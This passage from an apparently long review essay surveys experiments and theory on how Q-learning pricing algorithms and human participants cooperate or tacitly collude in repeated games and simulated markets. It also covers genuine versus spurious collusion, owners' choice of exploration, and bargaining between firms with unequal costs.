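| Optimizer | 10% | 8% | 57% |

People cooperated less with the imitator than with each other, although it behaved much as a person would. Merely knowing that the opponent was a machine seems to have reduced cooperation by 12 to 23 points. Participants in the S# studies did not know whether their opponent was a person or a program, so those studies may overstate how well people would cooperate with an opponent they knew was a program.

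At the two lower values of δ, participants learned to defect against the optimizer. More than half cooperated at the start of their first game, but almost none did by the tenth. At δ = 0.85, they could have learned to cooperate, since the optimizer always opened with cooperation, but they still cooperated with it less than with other people.

Many people took advantage of the optimizer instead. At δ = 0.85, participants earned an average of 87 points against it, and it earned 56. The two players' payoffs differ only when one defects alone, and then by 120 points, so a gap of 31 means that people defected against a cooperating optimizer in at least a quarter of rounds. The imitator, which only copied people, earned 63 points against them under the same conditions, more than the optimizer, which was trained to maximise its payoff. The optimizer had learned how people play against each other,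 and its training had ended before it faced people who played differently against it.

People may also respond poorly to a persistent partner whose strategy they know. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, participants knew they were playing a computer that followed grim trigger. Only 1–3% of them behaved exactly as a payoff-maximising player would in every game, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time.

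## Pricing algorithms and human sellers

Q-learners mostly cooperate less than people in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can cooperate more than people when setting prices. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Tobias Werner had Q-learners and people sell the same product in the same simulated market. Pairs of Q-learners kept the price almost as high as buyers would accept, while pairs of people charged over a quarter less, even after some practice.

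This kind of cooperation benefits the sellers at the buyers' expense. Economists call it collusion, or tacit collusion when the sellers reach it without communicating.

### The market

Two or three firms sell an identical product that costs nothing to make. In each round, every firm chooses a whole-number price from 0 to 5 without seeing the others' choices. Sixty computerised buyers each buy one unit from the cheapest firm, as long as it charges no more than 4. Firms that tie for the lowest price share the buyers equally.

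If two firms both charge 4, each sells 30 units and earns 120. If one cuts its price to 3, it sells all 60 units and earns 180, while its rival earns nothing. If both charge 3, each earns 90. With just these two prices, the market would be a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 3 is defection.

At a price of 1, no firm can gain by changing its price alone, so Werner treats 1 as the competitive price. Each firm then earns 30 if there are two firms and 20 if there are three. Every buyer buys one unit at any price up to 4, so any gain to sellers from a higher price is an equal loss to buyers.

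The continuation probability (δ) was 0.95. If the punishment for undercutting is a permanent return to the competitive price, a price of 4 can be an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.40 with two firms, or at least 0.625 with three. A third firm makes collusion harder because each firm's profit at a price of 4 falls to 80, while undercutting still earns 180.

Werner recruited 313 participants, who played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds and never met the same person in more than one game. The algorithms used the Q-learning rule from the prisoner's dilemma experiments and based each price on the previous round's prices. With six possible prices, each algorithm needs a table of 216 entries when there are two firms and 1,296 when there are three.

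Werner trained the algorithms against each other, then froze their policies. To choose a policy to play against people, Werner tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 simulated markets for each. Each run's score was its average profitability across all possible situations, multiplied by the share of situations in which the policy was a best response to its frozen rivals. For the markets with only algorithms, Werner used the winning training settings and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

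### Prices

The market price is the lowest price that any firm charges. The table gives averages over all three games for markets that included people.

| Sellers | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person and one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people and one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person and two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

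People learned to collude as they gained experience. Between the first game and the third, the average price rose from 2.14 to 2.84 in groups of two people and from 1.57 to 2.40 in groups of three. Pairs of algorithms charged significantly more than pairs of people in every game. Groups of three algorithms charged more than groups of three people in the first two games, but the difference was not significant in the third. The same pattern held when Werner had other participants play six games instead of three.

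In mixed markets with one person and either one or two algorithms, prices were at first similar to those in markets with two people, but in later games average prices jumped up and down every other round. With two people and one algorithm, the price fell to about 1 during the first game and stayed close to that level.

### Win-stay, lose-shift with prices

The algorithm that Werner selected charges 4 if every firm charged 4 or every firm charged 1 in the previous round. Otherwise, it charges 1. This strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, with a price of 4 as cooperation and a price of 1 as defection. The three-firm version differs slightly in a few situations that rarely arose.

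Suppose the algorithm and a rival firm both charge 4, and the rival cuts its price to 3 for one round. The rival earns 180 instead of 120. In the next round, the algorithm charges 1. If the rival also charges 1, each earns 30, and both return to 4 in the round after. The rival has gained 60 and then lost 90, or 85.5 when discounted by δ, so the price cut leaves it worse off.

A rival that tries to restore cooperation by immediately raising its price back to 4 does worse. It sells nothing, and because the two prices still differ, the algorithm charges 1 again. The algorithm returns to 4 only after both firms have charged 1 in the same round.

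A rival that keeps charging 3 earns 180 once and nothing after that, because the algorithm stays at 1. A rival could instead charge 3 only when the algorithm is about to charge 4, and charge 1 otherwise. Its profits would then alternate between 180 and 30, averaging 105 per round, which is less than the 120 it would earn by cooperating.

With three firms, the same strategy is profitable. A person facing two copies of the algorithm earns 80 per round by cooperating. By exploiting them, the person earns 180 and 20 in alternate rounds, an average of 100. Undercutting gains the person 100 and one round of punishment takes away only 60, so a single round can't deter undercutting at any continuation probability. Two rounds of punishment would be enough at δ = 0.95.

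This may be why the two market sizes produced different strategies. In two-firm markets, the 100 highest-scoring algorithms all learned exactly the strategy above. In three-firm markets, 37 of the 100 highest-scoring algorithms learned some version of win-stay, lose-shift, while 53 learned to punish for longer. Across all the training settings, 53% of three-firm algorithms learned to charge 1.

### How people responded

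Participants knew which firms used an algorithm but not how it worked or that it had taught itself. The algorithm's profits went to another participant who made no decisions, so people had the same reason to care about a rival's earnings whether the rival was a person or an algorithm.

Werner estimated the share of people who used each strategy in the third game. The table shows these shares and the average profit per round that each strategy earns.

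| Person's strategy | Profit against one algorithm | Share of people | Profit against two algorithms | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge 4 | 120 | 61% | 80 | 48% |
| Alternate between 3 and 1 | 105 | 29% | 100 | 29% |
| Alternate between 2 and 1 | 75 | 0% | 70 | 2% |
| Always charge 1 | 45 | 10% | 40 | 22% |

The jumps in price come from the exploiters, because the market price in their games alternates between 3 and 1. Exploitation was equally common in both kinds of market, although it was profitable only against two algorithms. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of around ten percentage points, but they suggest that many people did not find the best response to a fixed strategy even in their third game.

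Over the 11 rounds of the third game, people who exploited a single algorithm would have earned only 90 points (about €0.70) less than by cooperating. They also finished far ahead of the algorithm, which averages only 15 points per round against a player who exploits it. A wish to earn more than their rival could therefore explain their choice, as it could explain some deviations in the S# studies.

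A strategy that people can't exploit doesn't necessarily produce higher prices. Werner ran additional markets in which one person faced two algorithms that punished for longer, so that cooperating was the person's best response. Prices were lower than with win-stay, lose-shift in every game. Werner suggests that people found the more complex strategies harder to understand. S# avoided this problem in part by announcing its punishments, but Werner's algorithms could not send messages.

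### One algorithm among three firms

When two people shared a market with one algorithm, cooperation required all three firms to charge the same price. To restore cooperation after their prices differed, both people had to charge 1 in the same round and then 4 in the next. If either moved too early or too late, the algorithm went on charging 1 or soon returned to it. A few groups colluded at 4, but most people ended up always charging 1.

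The algorithm also prevented compromises on price. Three people can settle on a price of 2 or 3, which earns them more than competing. But if two people sell alongside the algorithm and both charge 3 in every round, it treats this as a deviation from 4 and keeps charging 1.

Prices were lower with one algorithm (1.32) than with three people (1.86). The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.07) because there were only seven independent groups of each kind. The result also depends on the algorithm's strategy. *Hybrid collusion* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) found that markets with two people and one algorithm were significantly more collusive than markets with three people. The algorithm in that study played tit-for-tat in a simpler market. Tit-for-tat may have helped because it goes back to cooperating once its rivals do, without first requiring everyone to charge a low price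 together.

Normann and Sternberg also found that telling people about the algorithm did not significantly affect collusion. But in Blonski and colleagues' experiment, people cooperated less with a program that imitated humans than with other people. It is therefore unclear how much Werner's participants were reacting to the label "algorithm" and how much to its prices.

A firm may not benefit from being the only one to use an algorithm. In *Hybrid collusion*, the firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its rivals. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied the decision to hand pricing over to an algorithm and found lower prices in both algorithm treatments than in the baseline.

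In Werner's two-firm markets, the price rose only when both sellers were algorithms. Assad and colleagues found something similar at German petrol stations. An August 2022 draft of *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* reports that margins in local markets with two stations did not increase when one station adopted a pricing algorithm but rose by 28% when both did. The 28% figure comes from a 2020 version of the petrol study. Pricing software is usually proprietary, so Assad and colleagues could not observe the algorithms. The stations may not have used Q-learning, and it is impossible to tell from higher margins alone whether their algorithms had learned to punish price cuts.

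### Why the prisoner's dilemma gave a different result

Relative to the punishment, the temptation to deviate is the same in the two-firm market as in the prisoner's dilemma with R = 40. A firm gains 60 by undercutting and loses 90 in a round of punishment, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma gains 10 by defecting and loses 15. In both games, one round of punishment is therefore enough to deter a deviation if the continuation probability is at least 0.67.

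At R = 40 and δ = 0.95, people cooperated in 83% of choices, compared with 55% for Q-learners with standard exploration and 85% for those that explored more. In the market, two algorithms kept the price 99% of the way from the competitive price to the maximum, while two people reached 61% in their third game. The cooperation rates and price percentages are not directly comparable, because the lowest price sets the market price. If one seller charges 4 and the other charges 1, half of the sellers are cooperating, but the market counts as fully competitive. Even so, the algorithms seem to have done better in the market than in the choices at R = 40 and δ = 0.95, and people seem to have done worse.

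The number of actions could explain part of this. Two people choosing among six prices have more ways to misunderstand each other than two people choosing between cooperation and defection. Kasberger and colleagues caution that a game with two actions may not capture how firms compete when they have more. But the two experiments also differ in their payoffs and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of actions. Removing prices from Werner's market wouldn't isolate it either, because that would also change the incentives. If firms could charge only 3 or 4, the harshest punishment would leave a deviating firm with 90 per round instead of 30.

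The effect of selecting the algorithm is easier to assess. In the 2022 draft, the average price over all 10,000 training combinations was 3.51 with two algorithms and 1.57 with three. Two average algorithms therefore colluded more than two people did in any of the three games. With three firms, average algorithms did about as well as people in their first game, and people did significantly better by their third. Selection can account for the algorithms' early lead in three-firm markets, but not for their lead in two-firm markets.

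The training settings still matter, because the pricing algorithms explored for far longer. With the selected two-firm settings, the chance of a random choice fell to 50% after about 69 million rounds, compared with about 1,300 in the standard prisoner's dilemma runs. The pricing algorithms' larger table requires more exploration, but not nearly enough to account for this difference. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same temptation and δ, extra exploration was enough for Q-learners to match people. Extra exploration could therefore explain much of their better performance in the market, although nobody has trained them in both games with equivalent settings.

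How players were matched can't explain why the two studies' results differ, because both studies trained each algorithm with the same partners throughout and gave people new partners for each game. Stable partners may still have helped the pricing algorithms, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma. Werner did not train algorithms with changing partners, so it isn't known whether they would still reach 3.97.

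Human experience clearly matters in three-firm markets, where people caught up with the algorithms by their third game. In two-firm markets, people still hadn't caught up after six games. People in Kasberger and colleagues' sessions, which had up to 15 games, ended up cooperating almost always at δ = 0.95. The studies can't show whether pairs of sellers would approach a price of 4 with that much practice.

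Werner varied the number of firms within a single experiment. Adding a third firm lowered the price by 1.72 for algorithms but by only 0.44 for people in their third game. With three firms, one round of punishment was too mild to deter undercutting. One round is also too mild a deterrent in the prisoner's dilemma with R = 32, where Q-learners seldom learned win-stay, lose-shift. Q-learners outperformed people only in games where one round of punishment was enough to deter defection, apart from their early lead over inexperienced groups of three. That condition does not guarantee cooperation, since it also held in the prisoner's dilemma with R = 40 and δ = 0.90, where Q-learners with standard exploration fell well short of people.

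## Q-learners that never learn that defection pays

Werner's two-firm algorithms kept prices high with a strategy that made undercutting unprofitable. Other Q-learners have kept prices high in markets where nothing could deter undercutting, so incentives can't explain their cooperation. These Q-learners are the clearest examples of agents that cooperate because they have never learned what defection would earn them.

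In their 2023 article, Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if a scheme of reward and punishment sustains the high prices, so that a firm would lose by cutting its price. They call it spurious if a price cut would be profitable but the algorithms have failed to discover this. Observers can't tell the two apart from prices alone.

### Games in which cooperation cannot be an equilibrium

Researchers can rule out genuine collusion by removing the learners' memory or the weight they give to future profits. A memoryless learner keeps one estimate per action and can't react to what its rival did in the last round, so it can't punish. A learner with a discount factor near zero can't be deterred, because punishment comes later and it gives later losses almost no weight. Either way, the only equilibrium is the competitive price, and a learner that settles on a higher price could earn more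 by changing it.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found large, stable profit margins in both cases. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues recreated their market, in which two firms sell an identical product that costs 1 per unit to make to buyers who will pay up to 2. The firms choose from 15 prices, and the lowest one above cost, about 1.07, is the competitive price.

Calvano and colleagues then compared two ways of exploring. The first was random exploration that gradually fades, which Kasberger and colleagues also used. The second was optimistic initialisation, in which the learner always picks the action with the highest estimate, but every estimate starts far too high. Each action it tries does worse than expected, so that action's estimate falls and the learner moves on to another, until the estimates are in line with actual payoffs.

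Memoryless learners that explored at random almost always settled on a price of 1.07, and never more than one step above it. Those with optimistic initialisation settled on much higher prices. The same difference appeared when the learners could remember one round but had a discount factor near zero. As the discount factor rose, the learners that explored at random charged more, eventually earning over 80% of monopoly profits. They punished forced price cuts, whereas the optimistic learners in the two test cases did not.

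A likely reason is that optimistic learners do most of their exploring early, while their rival is also trying different prices. An estimate from that period can be badly wrong once the rival has settled down, and nothing then leads the learner to try the price again. Random exploration makes the learner retry the price and update its estimate.

Learners can also fail to discover that defection pays when their random exploration fades too quickly. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, firms chose how much to produce, and cooperating meant restricting output. Learners with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than learners with both. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to exploration fading before the learners could find that producing more paid better.

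The prisoner's dilemma results of Kasberger and colleagues mostly pass this test. Their Q-learners never cooperated in the one version where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. But some of the cooperation was spurious even in versions where it could be an equilibrium, because it came from pairs that followed win-shift, lose-shift.

### Why a low estimate can last

Suppose a Q-learner plays the prisoner's dilemma with R = 40 and δ = 0.90 against a partner who now always cooperates. Cooperating forever is worth 40/(1 − 0.90) = 400, and defecting forever is worth 500. But the learner's estimate of the value of defecting after mutual cooperation is only 300, perhaps because its partner used to defect a lot. So it cooperates, except when it explores.

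Now it defects once at random and gets 50. If it values the next state at 400 and its learning rate is 0.15, the new estimate is

0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × (50 + 0.90 × 400) = 316.5.

The estimate is still far below 400, so the learner goes back to cooperating. One defection followed by a return to cooperation is worth 410, and if the next state's value stays at 400, each further trial closes 15% of the remaining distance to that figure. After 14 trials the estimate is 398.7, and after 15 it is 400.4. The learner starts to defect by choice only at that point, and can then discover that defecting every round is worth 500.

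When the chance of a random choice is 1%, the learner defects by accident in only one round in 200, so fifteen trials take about 3,000 rounds. Exploration also keeps fading. With the standard settings of Kasberger and colleagues, a learner that settles into cooperation after round 8,000 can expect fewer than 15 more accidental defections in the rest of the game, so it may well keep cooperating forever with a partner it could exploit.

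A Q-learner that underestimates the value of defecting avoids it, and so doesn't collect the evidence that would raise its estimate. Overestimates get corrected because the learner defects, gets less than it expected and lowers the estimate.

Against a partner who punishes defection, the same low estimate of 300 is still wrong but leads to the right choice. If both players follow win-stay, lose-shift, one defection brings 50, then 25 in a round of mutual defection, and then a return to cooperation. The total value is 50 + 0.90 × 25 + 0.81 × 400 = 396.5, which is less than the 400 from continued cooperation. Two learners with identical tables can therefore cooperate for different reasons, one because defecting would earn it less and the other because it hasn't learned that defecting would earn it more.

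### Learners that defect together

Some learners find out many times that defection pays and still return to cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how this happens to memoryless Q-learners. In its prisoner's dilemma, two players have $2 each and can put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If both contribute, each ends up with 2g. If only one contributes, that player gets g and the other gets 2 + g. If neither contributes, each keeps the $2.

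The learners go through a cycle:

1. Both mostly cooperate. Their occasional random defections earn 2 + g, so their estimates for defecting gradually rise.
2. One learner's estimate for defecting overtakes its estimate for cooperating, and it starts to defect. The other now gets only g for cooperating, and soon defects too.
3. Both get 2. They defect in nearly every round, so their estimates for defecting fall quickly. They rarely try cooperating, so those estimates barely change.
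4. Cooperating has the higher estimate again, and both go back to it.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, because the two learners' estimates move together even though they explore independently. During mutual defection, the estimate for cooperating is wrong because it still reflects what cooperation earned when both players were cooperating.

The cycle depends on learning about one action much faster than the other. If a learner explores in 10% of rounds, choosing between the two actions with equal probability, it takes its preferred action in 95% of all rounds and updates that action's estimate 19 times as often as the other's. More exploration reduces the imbalance. For two learners that start with the same estimates and change them in very small steps, Banchio and Mantegazza calculate that cooperation disappears once the exploration rate reaches 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

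| g | Payoff if both cooperate | Payoff to a lone defector | Exploration rate that ends cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 42% |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 67% |

Researchers usually set exploration to 10% or less, which is below all three thresholds. Below the threshold, the learners' initial estimates determine whether they end up in the cycle or in constant defection. In the cycle, they cooperate at least half the time. However, the formula may overestimate the threshold when g is low. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, simulated the same game and detected no coupling when g was below 1.4.

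The cycle disappears if, after each round, the learners also work out what the other action would have earned and update both estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners that update all their estimates at the same speed learn to defect in this game. So the original learners cooperated because they lacked this information, which is strong evidence that they were unable to defect.

The same change doesn't end genuine collusion. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested learners that had memory, updated every estimate and assumed their rivals would price competitively. Calvano and colleagues point out that these learners still colluded when collusion could be an equilibrium.

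### Getting stuck

In *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) argue that the high prices of memoryless learners come entirely from insufficient learning. They study a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition. Without exploration, two learners can get stuck on any common price. With rare but continual exploration, the learners eventually spend almost all their time at the competitive equilibrium, because a series of single experiments can lead them there from any higher price.

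This result describes a different limit from spontaneous coupling, in which learners that never stop exploring keep returning to cooperation, so the two need not conflict. Banchio and Mantegazza fix the exploration rate and make each update very small. Xu and Zhao fix the size of the updates, let the exploration rate shrink toward zero and consider an unlimited number of rounds. A simulation can end long before the learners reach the outcome that Xu and Zhao predict.

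Xu and Zhao also describe how learners get stuck. Early in training, the learners' estimates are too high because each update includes the highest estimate for the next round. Two sellers undercut each other until even the winner earns less than its estimate for such a low price. Both then jump to higher prices and start undercutting again. Eventually they may happen to jump to the same high price when exploration has almost stopped. The estimate for that price then rises while the others don't change, and the remaining experiments are too few to move the sellers off it.

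Learners with memory can also get stuck. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, consider firms whose estimates all start at zero and which stop exploring after a fixed number of rounds. If every firm happens to charge the high price in all of those rounds, each firm's estimate for the high price rises, while its estimate for undercutting stays at zero because it has never tried it. Once exploration ends, all the firms charge the high price forever.

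Chica and colleagues prove that firms get stuck this way with positive probability, and they calculate a minimum for that probability. The minimum is at most 1 in 16 for two firms with two possible prices, and at most about 1 in 50,000 for two firms with 15. The true probability may be much higher, because the calculation covers only one of the ways firms can get stuck. The same argument applies to the competitive price if it earns the firms a profit, so the price they get stuck on may depend on chance.

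These firms have no punishment in their Q-tables because they have never been in a situation that would call for it. Chica and colleagues therefore warn that regulators who look for punishment could miss high prices of this kind. They also show that a learner can learn a grim trigger strategy, which supports genuine collusion if firms are patient enough.

If a firm has explored long enough to try undercutting many times, a low estimate for undercutting reflects how its rivals responded. Forcing the firm to cut its price can show whether they do respond.

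### Forcing a price cut

In a 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners in a market with 15 prices, a discount factor of 0.95 and a memory of one round. The two products were similar but not identical, so the cheaper firm didn't win every buyer. After training, the learners earned about 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought over competition. In each of 1,000 separately trained pairs, the researchers then forced one learner to cut its price for a single round and let both follow their learned strategies afterward.

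The rival usually cut its own price in response. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to 1.54, in the next round. The two then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases returned to the old level within five to seven rounds. In this example, the forced cut lowered the deviating firm's discounted profits by 3–4% on average. Across all pairs, the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

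The learner that had been forced to cut its price didn't return to the old price when it regained control, even though its rival's price had still been high in the previous round. After a small forced cut, it went even lower, and so did its rival. This would be unexpected if the pair were simply drifting back to its usual prices, but it makes sense if the learner had come to expect punishment.

Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best response to each learner's final strategy. In about half of the pairs, both learners were already playing a best response. On average, a learner could have gained only 0.2% by switching to a better strategy. An algorithm that resumes learning may well find a way to exploit its partner, as in Courthoud's retraining result, but in this market there was usually little to gain.

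When Calvano and colleagues trained new learners with lower discount factors, collusion declined, as it should if it depends on incentives. The learners' share of the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35, and the limited choice of prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points. The share rose slightly as the discount factor fell further, which incentives can't explain. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower discount factor also makes new payoffs count for more in each update, which can disrupt learning.

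In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) found similar results when two firms took turns setting prices. With only a few prices to choose from, the Q-learners often reached collusive equilibria, which they sustained by punishing deviations and then returning to cooperation. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which prices drifted down and then jumped back up. Average prices were still above the competitive level, but the cycles were generally not equilibria, meaning that at least one firm could have earned more by changing its strategy.

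Epivent and Lambin found that the learners in the 2020 experiment start price wars when a rival raises its price, as well as when it cuts it. Calvano and colleagues reply that this doesn't make the collusion spurious, since grim trigger also punishes any departure from the agreed price, up or down. They admit it is puzzling that learners would arrive at such punishments by trial and error.

Another way to test the role of punishment is to discourage it during training. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) reduced a learner's payoff in proportion to how much its choices depended on whether its rival had just defected. Collusion fell substantially, both in markets where firms chose prices and in those where they chose quantities.

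This is what one would expect if punishment had been keeping prices high. But the method also separately steers learners toward the competitive outcome, so the overall decline doesn't show how much removing punishment contributed.

The tests on memoryless learners and the forced price cuts together suggest that Q-learners can cooperate either because they have an incentive to or because they never learn that defection pays. Incentives explain most of the collusion among learners that remember the last round, care about the future and explore at random for a long time. Failure to learn is the better explanation when learners lack memory, ignore the future or stop exploring too soon.

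### Whether firms would use such algorithms

Q-learners take a very long time to learn genuine collusion. In the 2020 experiment, a typical pair took 850,000 rounds to settle. Firms that changed their prices every hour would need 97 years to play that many rounds, and firms that changed them every minute would need more than a year and a half. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm's objective.

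Den Boer and colleagues also object to how closely the experiments coordinate the firms. All the firms use the same algorithm with the same settings and possible prices, and start at the same moment. The firms keep using this algorithm even though the first alternative pricing rule the critics tried did better. The critics think this much coordination suggests that the firms would need an explicit agreement.

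The objection about time is weaker than it first appears, because prices start to rise long before learning is complete, as Calvano and colleagues note. They also cite work by Frick showing that algorithms that learn a strategy and its value at the same time can learn genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning. Firms could also train their algorithms in simulation, as Werner did before pairing them with people. But the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study in which collusion broke down when algorithms moved from their training environment to the market.

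The objection about coordination is harder to answer. If a firm can earn more by replacing its Q-learner, the collusion lasts only while the firm is unable or unwilling to replace it. The experiments assign each firm its algorithm, so they can't show whether a firm would choose one that is bad at discovering profitable price cuts.

### Choosing not to explore

In Conjeaud's model, two owners each use a memoryless Q-learner and simultaneously choose how often it explores. The learners then play a social dilemma for an unlimited number of rounds, and each owner receives the long-run average payoff. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium where each owner picks a single exploration rate, both earn more than they would from mutual defection.

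Never exploring is one such equilibrium. Suppose one owner chooses no exploration and the other chooses some. The learner that doesn't explore eventually meets a long run of defections, switches to defecting and never switches back. The other learner then defects too, except when it explores and happens to pick cooperation. In Banchio and Mantegazza's game with g = 1.7 and an exploration rate of 10%, this happens in 5% of rounds. Its owner averages 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1.7 = 1.985 per round, while the other owner averages 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 3.7 = 2.085.

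If neither learner explores, each owner averages at least 2 in the long run. With some initial estimates, both learners start by cooperating, each round of cooperation raises their estimates of its value, and they never try anything else. The expected payoff is therefore above 2. An owner who switched to an exploring learner would end up with less than 2, so neither owner wants to switch.

The same reasoning rules out equilibria without collusion, because an owner earning 2 or less could always do better by choosing not to explore.

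Conjeaud calls the result "reactive commitment", because a learner that doesn't explore can cooperate without letting its partner exploit it forever. But its reaction can be slow. For example, when g = 1.7, a learner with a discount factor of 0.90 and a learning rate of 0.1 might settle on estimates of 34 for cooperating and 30 for defecting. If its partner then defects in every round, the learner's estimate for cooperating falls gradually toward 17. It takes 27 rounds to drop below 30, and the partner gets 3.7 instead of 3.4 in each of them. Conjeaud's owners ignore this temporary gain because they care only about long-run averages, but it would matter to an owner who expected a short game.

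Conjeaud simulated a market with 15 prices and found another equilibrium, in which both owners chose moderate exploration. From most starting points, the owners' best responses led to this equilibrium rather than to zero exploration. A learner that explores more than its partner learns sooner that defection is profitable, and exploits the partner until the partner learns this too. Both owners therefore choose more exploration than would be best for them jointly. But if either chooses too much, cooperation disappears altogether, so each has a reason to limit exploration.

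An owner who turns off exploration chooses a program that may never learn that defection pays. The program can't defect profitably because it lacks the necessary information, which the owner could have let it gather. The choice is therefore a commitment by the owner, provided that the owner can't replace the program later.

The commitment works differently from Schelling's bet, which is useless unless the seller knows about it. Conjeaud's owners choose simultaneously, so neither can influence the other's choice. The commitment benefits an owner through the other owner's program, which learns from how its partner plays and needs no information about the commitment itself.

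In the model, owners can vary only how much their Q-learners explore. Den Boer and colleagues found that another pricing rule can outperform Q-learning, so owners with more options might not choose a Q-learner.

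## Learning to divide a surplus

In most of the games so far, the two players were in identical positions, so an equal division was the obvious choice. When one player is stronger, the two also have to agree on how much each will get. A player who holds out may then get a larger share, but if both hold out, they may get nothing.

### Q-learners with unequal costs

In *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of Q-learners to run firms with different production costs. In each round, each firm chooses to produce 0 to 45 units, and every unit sells for 91 minus the firms' total output. The firms cooperate by producing less, which raises the price.

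The researchers set up seven markets. In the first, each firm pays 19 to make a unit. From each market to the next, one firm's cost falls by 3 and the other's rises by 3, until the costs reach 1 and 37. If the firms met only once, their equilibrium output would total 48 units in every market, but the low-cost firm's part would rise from 24 units in the first market to 42 in the last. Each firm's competitive profit is its profit in this equilibrium.

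The firms' total profit would be highest if the high-cost firm shut down. But that firm would then earn nothing, and the low-cost firm has no way to pay it for staying out. An agreement that gives both firms a profit therefore yields a smaller total. The best such agreements lie on the efficient frontier, where neither firm can earn more unless the other earns less.

Economists have proposed several rules for choosing a point on the frontier. Under equal relative gains, a rule from Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, both firms earn the same multiple of what they would get without an agreement:

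(profit of firm 1) / (disagreement profit of firm 1) = (profit of firm 2) / (disagreement profit of firm 2).

The disagreement profit can be the competitive profit or the security value. In the middle market, costs are 10 and 28. If its rival produces the maximum of 45 units, a low-cost firm that makes q units earns (91 − 45 − q − 10)q = (36 − q)q. This is highest at q = 18, so the firm's security value is 324. The high-cost firm's is 81, so the low-cost firm should earn four times as much. On the frontier, that ratio gives profits of about 1,144 and 286.

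The table shows what several rules imply for this market, calculated from the model Martin and colleagues used. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each firm gains the same fraction of the difference between its disagreement profit and its monopoly profit.

| Rule | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1,089 | 225 | 1,314 |
| Highest joint profit | 1,640 | 0 | 1,640 |
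| Equal split | 610 | 610 | 1,220 |
| Equal relative gains, from security values | 1,144 | 286 | 1,430 |
| Equal relative gains, from competitive profits | 1,206 | 249 | 1,455 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, from competitive profits | 1,136 | 291 | 1,427 |
| Nash bargaining solution, from competitive profits | 1,168 | 272 | 1,440 |

The rule of equal relative gains from security values came closest to predicting the Q-learners' total profits. Its typical error across the seven markets was about 26 points, on totals that ranged from about 1,275 to 1,800. The typical error was 89 for the competitive equilibrium, 204 for the highest joint profit and 382 for the equal split. The equal-gains rule was less accurate on output, which it underestimated.

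The lead of equal relative gains over the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which had a typical error of 29, is too small to mean much. In a second set of markets, where only the high-cost firm's cost varied, the order reversed, with errors of 18 for Kalai–Smorodinsky and 40 for equal relative gains. The researchers did not test the Nash bargaining solution, but its prediction for the middle market is also very similar to those of the other two rules. The results rule out an equal split between unequal firms and the shutdown of the high-cost firm, but they can't show which compromise between those outcomes the learners follow.

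These errors also apply only to totals. The evidence on shares comes from a plot of each firm's profits. In all seven markets, the profits are close to those that would give the firms equal relative gains.

The plot also shows that outcomes were on or close to the efficient frontier. With equal costs, the two firms together earned about 1,275. The competitive equilibrium would have given them 1,152 and the maximum was 1,296, so they captured about 85% of the possible gain.

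In the most unequal market, total profits were about 1,800, the same as in the competitive equilibrium. The learners could still have been cooperating. Under equal relative gains, the low-cost firm would earn about 1,751, slightly less than its competitive profit of 1,764, and the high-cost firm would earn about 70, nearly double its competitive profit of 36. Martin and colleagues write that both firms earned significantly more than their competitive profits at every level of inequality, but both could not have done so in this market if the total was about 1,800.

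The cooperation seems to be mostly genuine. Learners without memory ended up close to the competitive equilibrium. To test learners with memory, the researchers made one firm switch for one round to the output that would earn it the most in that round, then let both firms follow their learned policies for 40 rounds. In more than 60% of runs, neither firm could gain this way, while the low-cost firm could gain in about 15%. Missed chances to gain don't explain the low output, because firms produced about half a unit more in the runs where neither could gain than in the others.

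### People with unequal costs

People find this kind of market much harder. *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly* (Fischer and Normann, 2019) reports an experiment whose payoffs Martin and colleagues later included among their own. Participants who couldn't communicate failed to cooperate and essentially played the competitive equilibrium. When they could communicate, high-cost firms gained at the expense of low-cost firms, and bargaining solutions did not predict the outcomes well.

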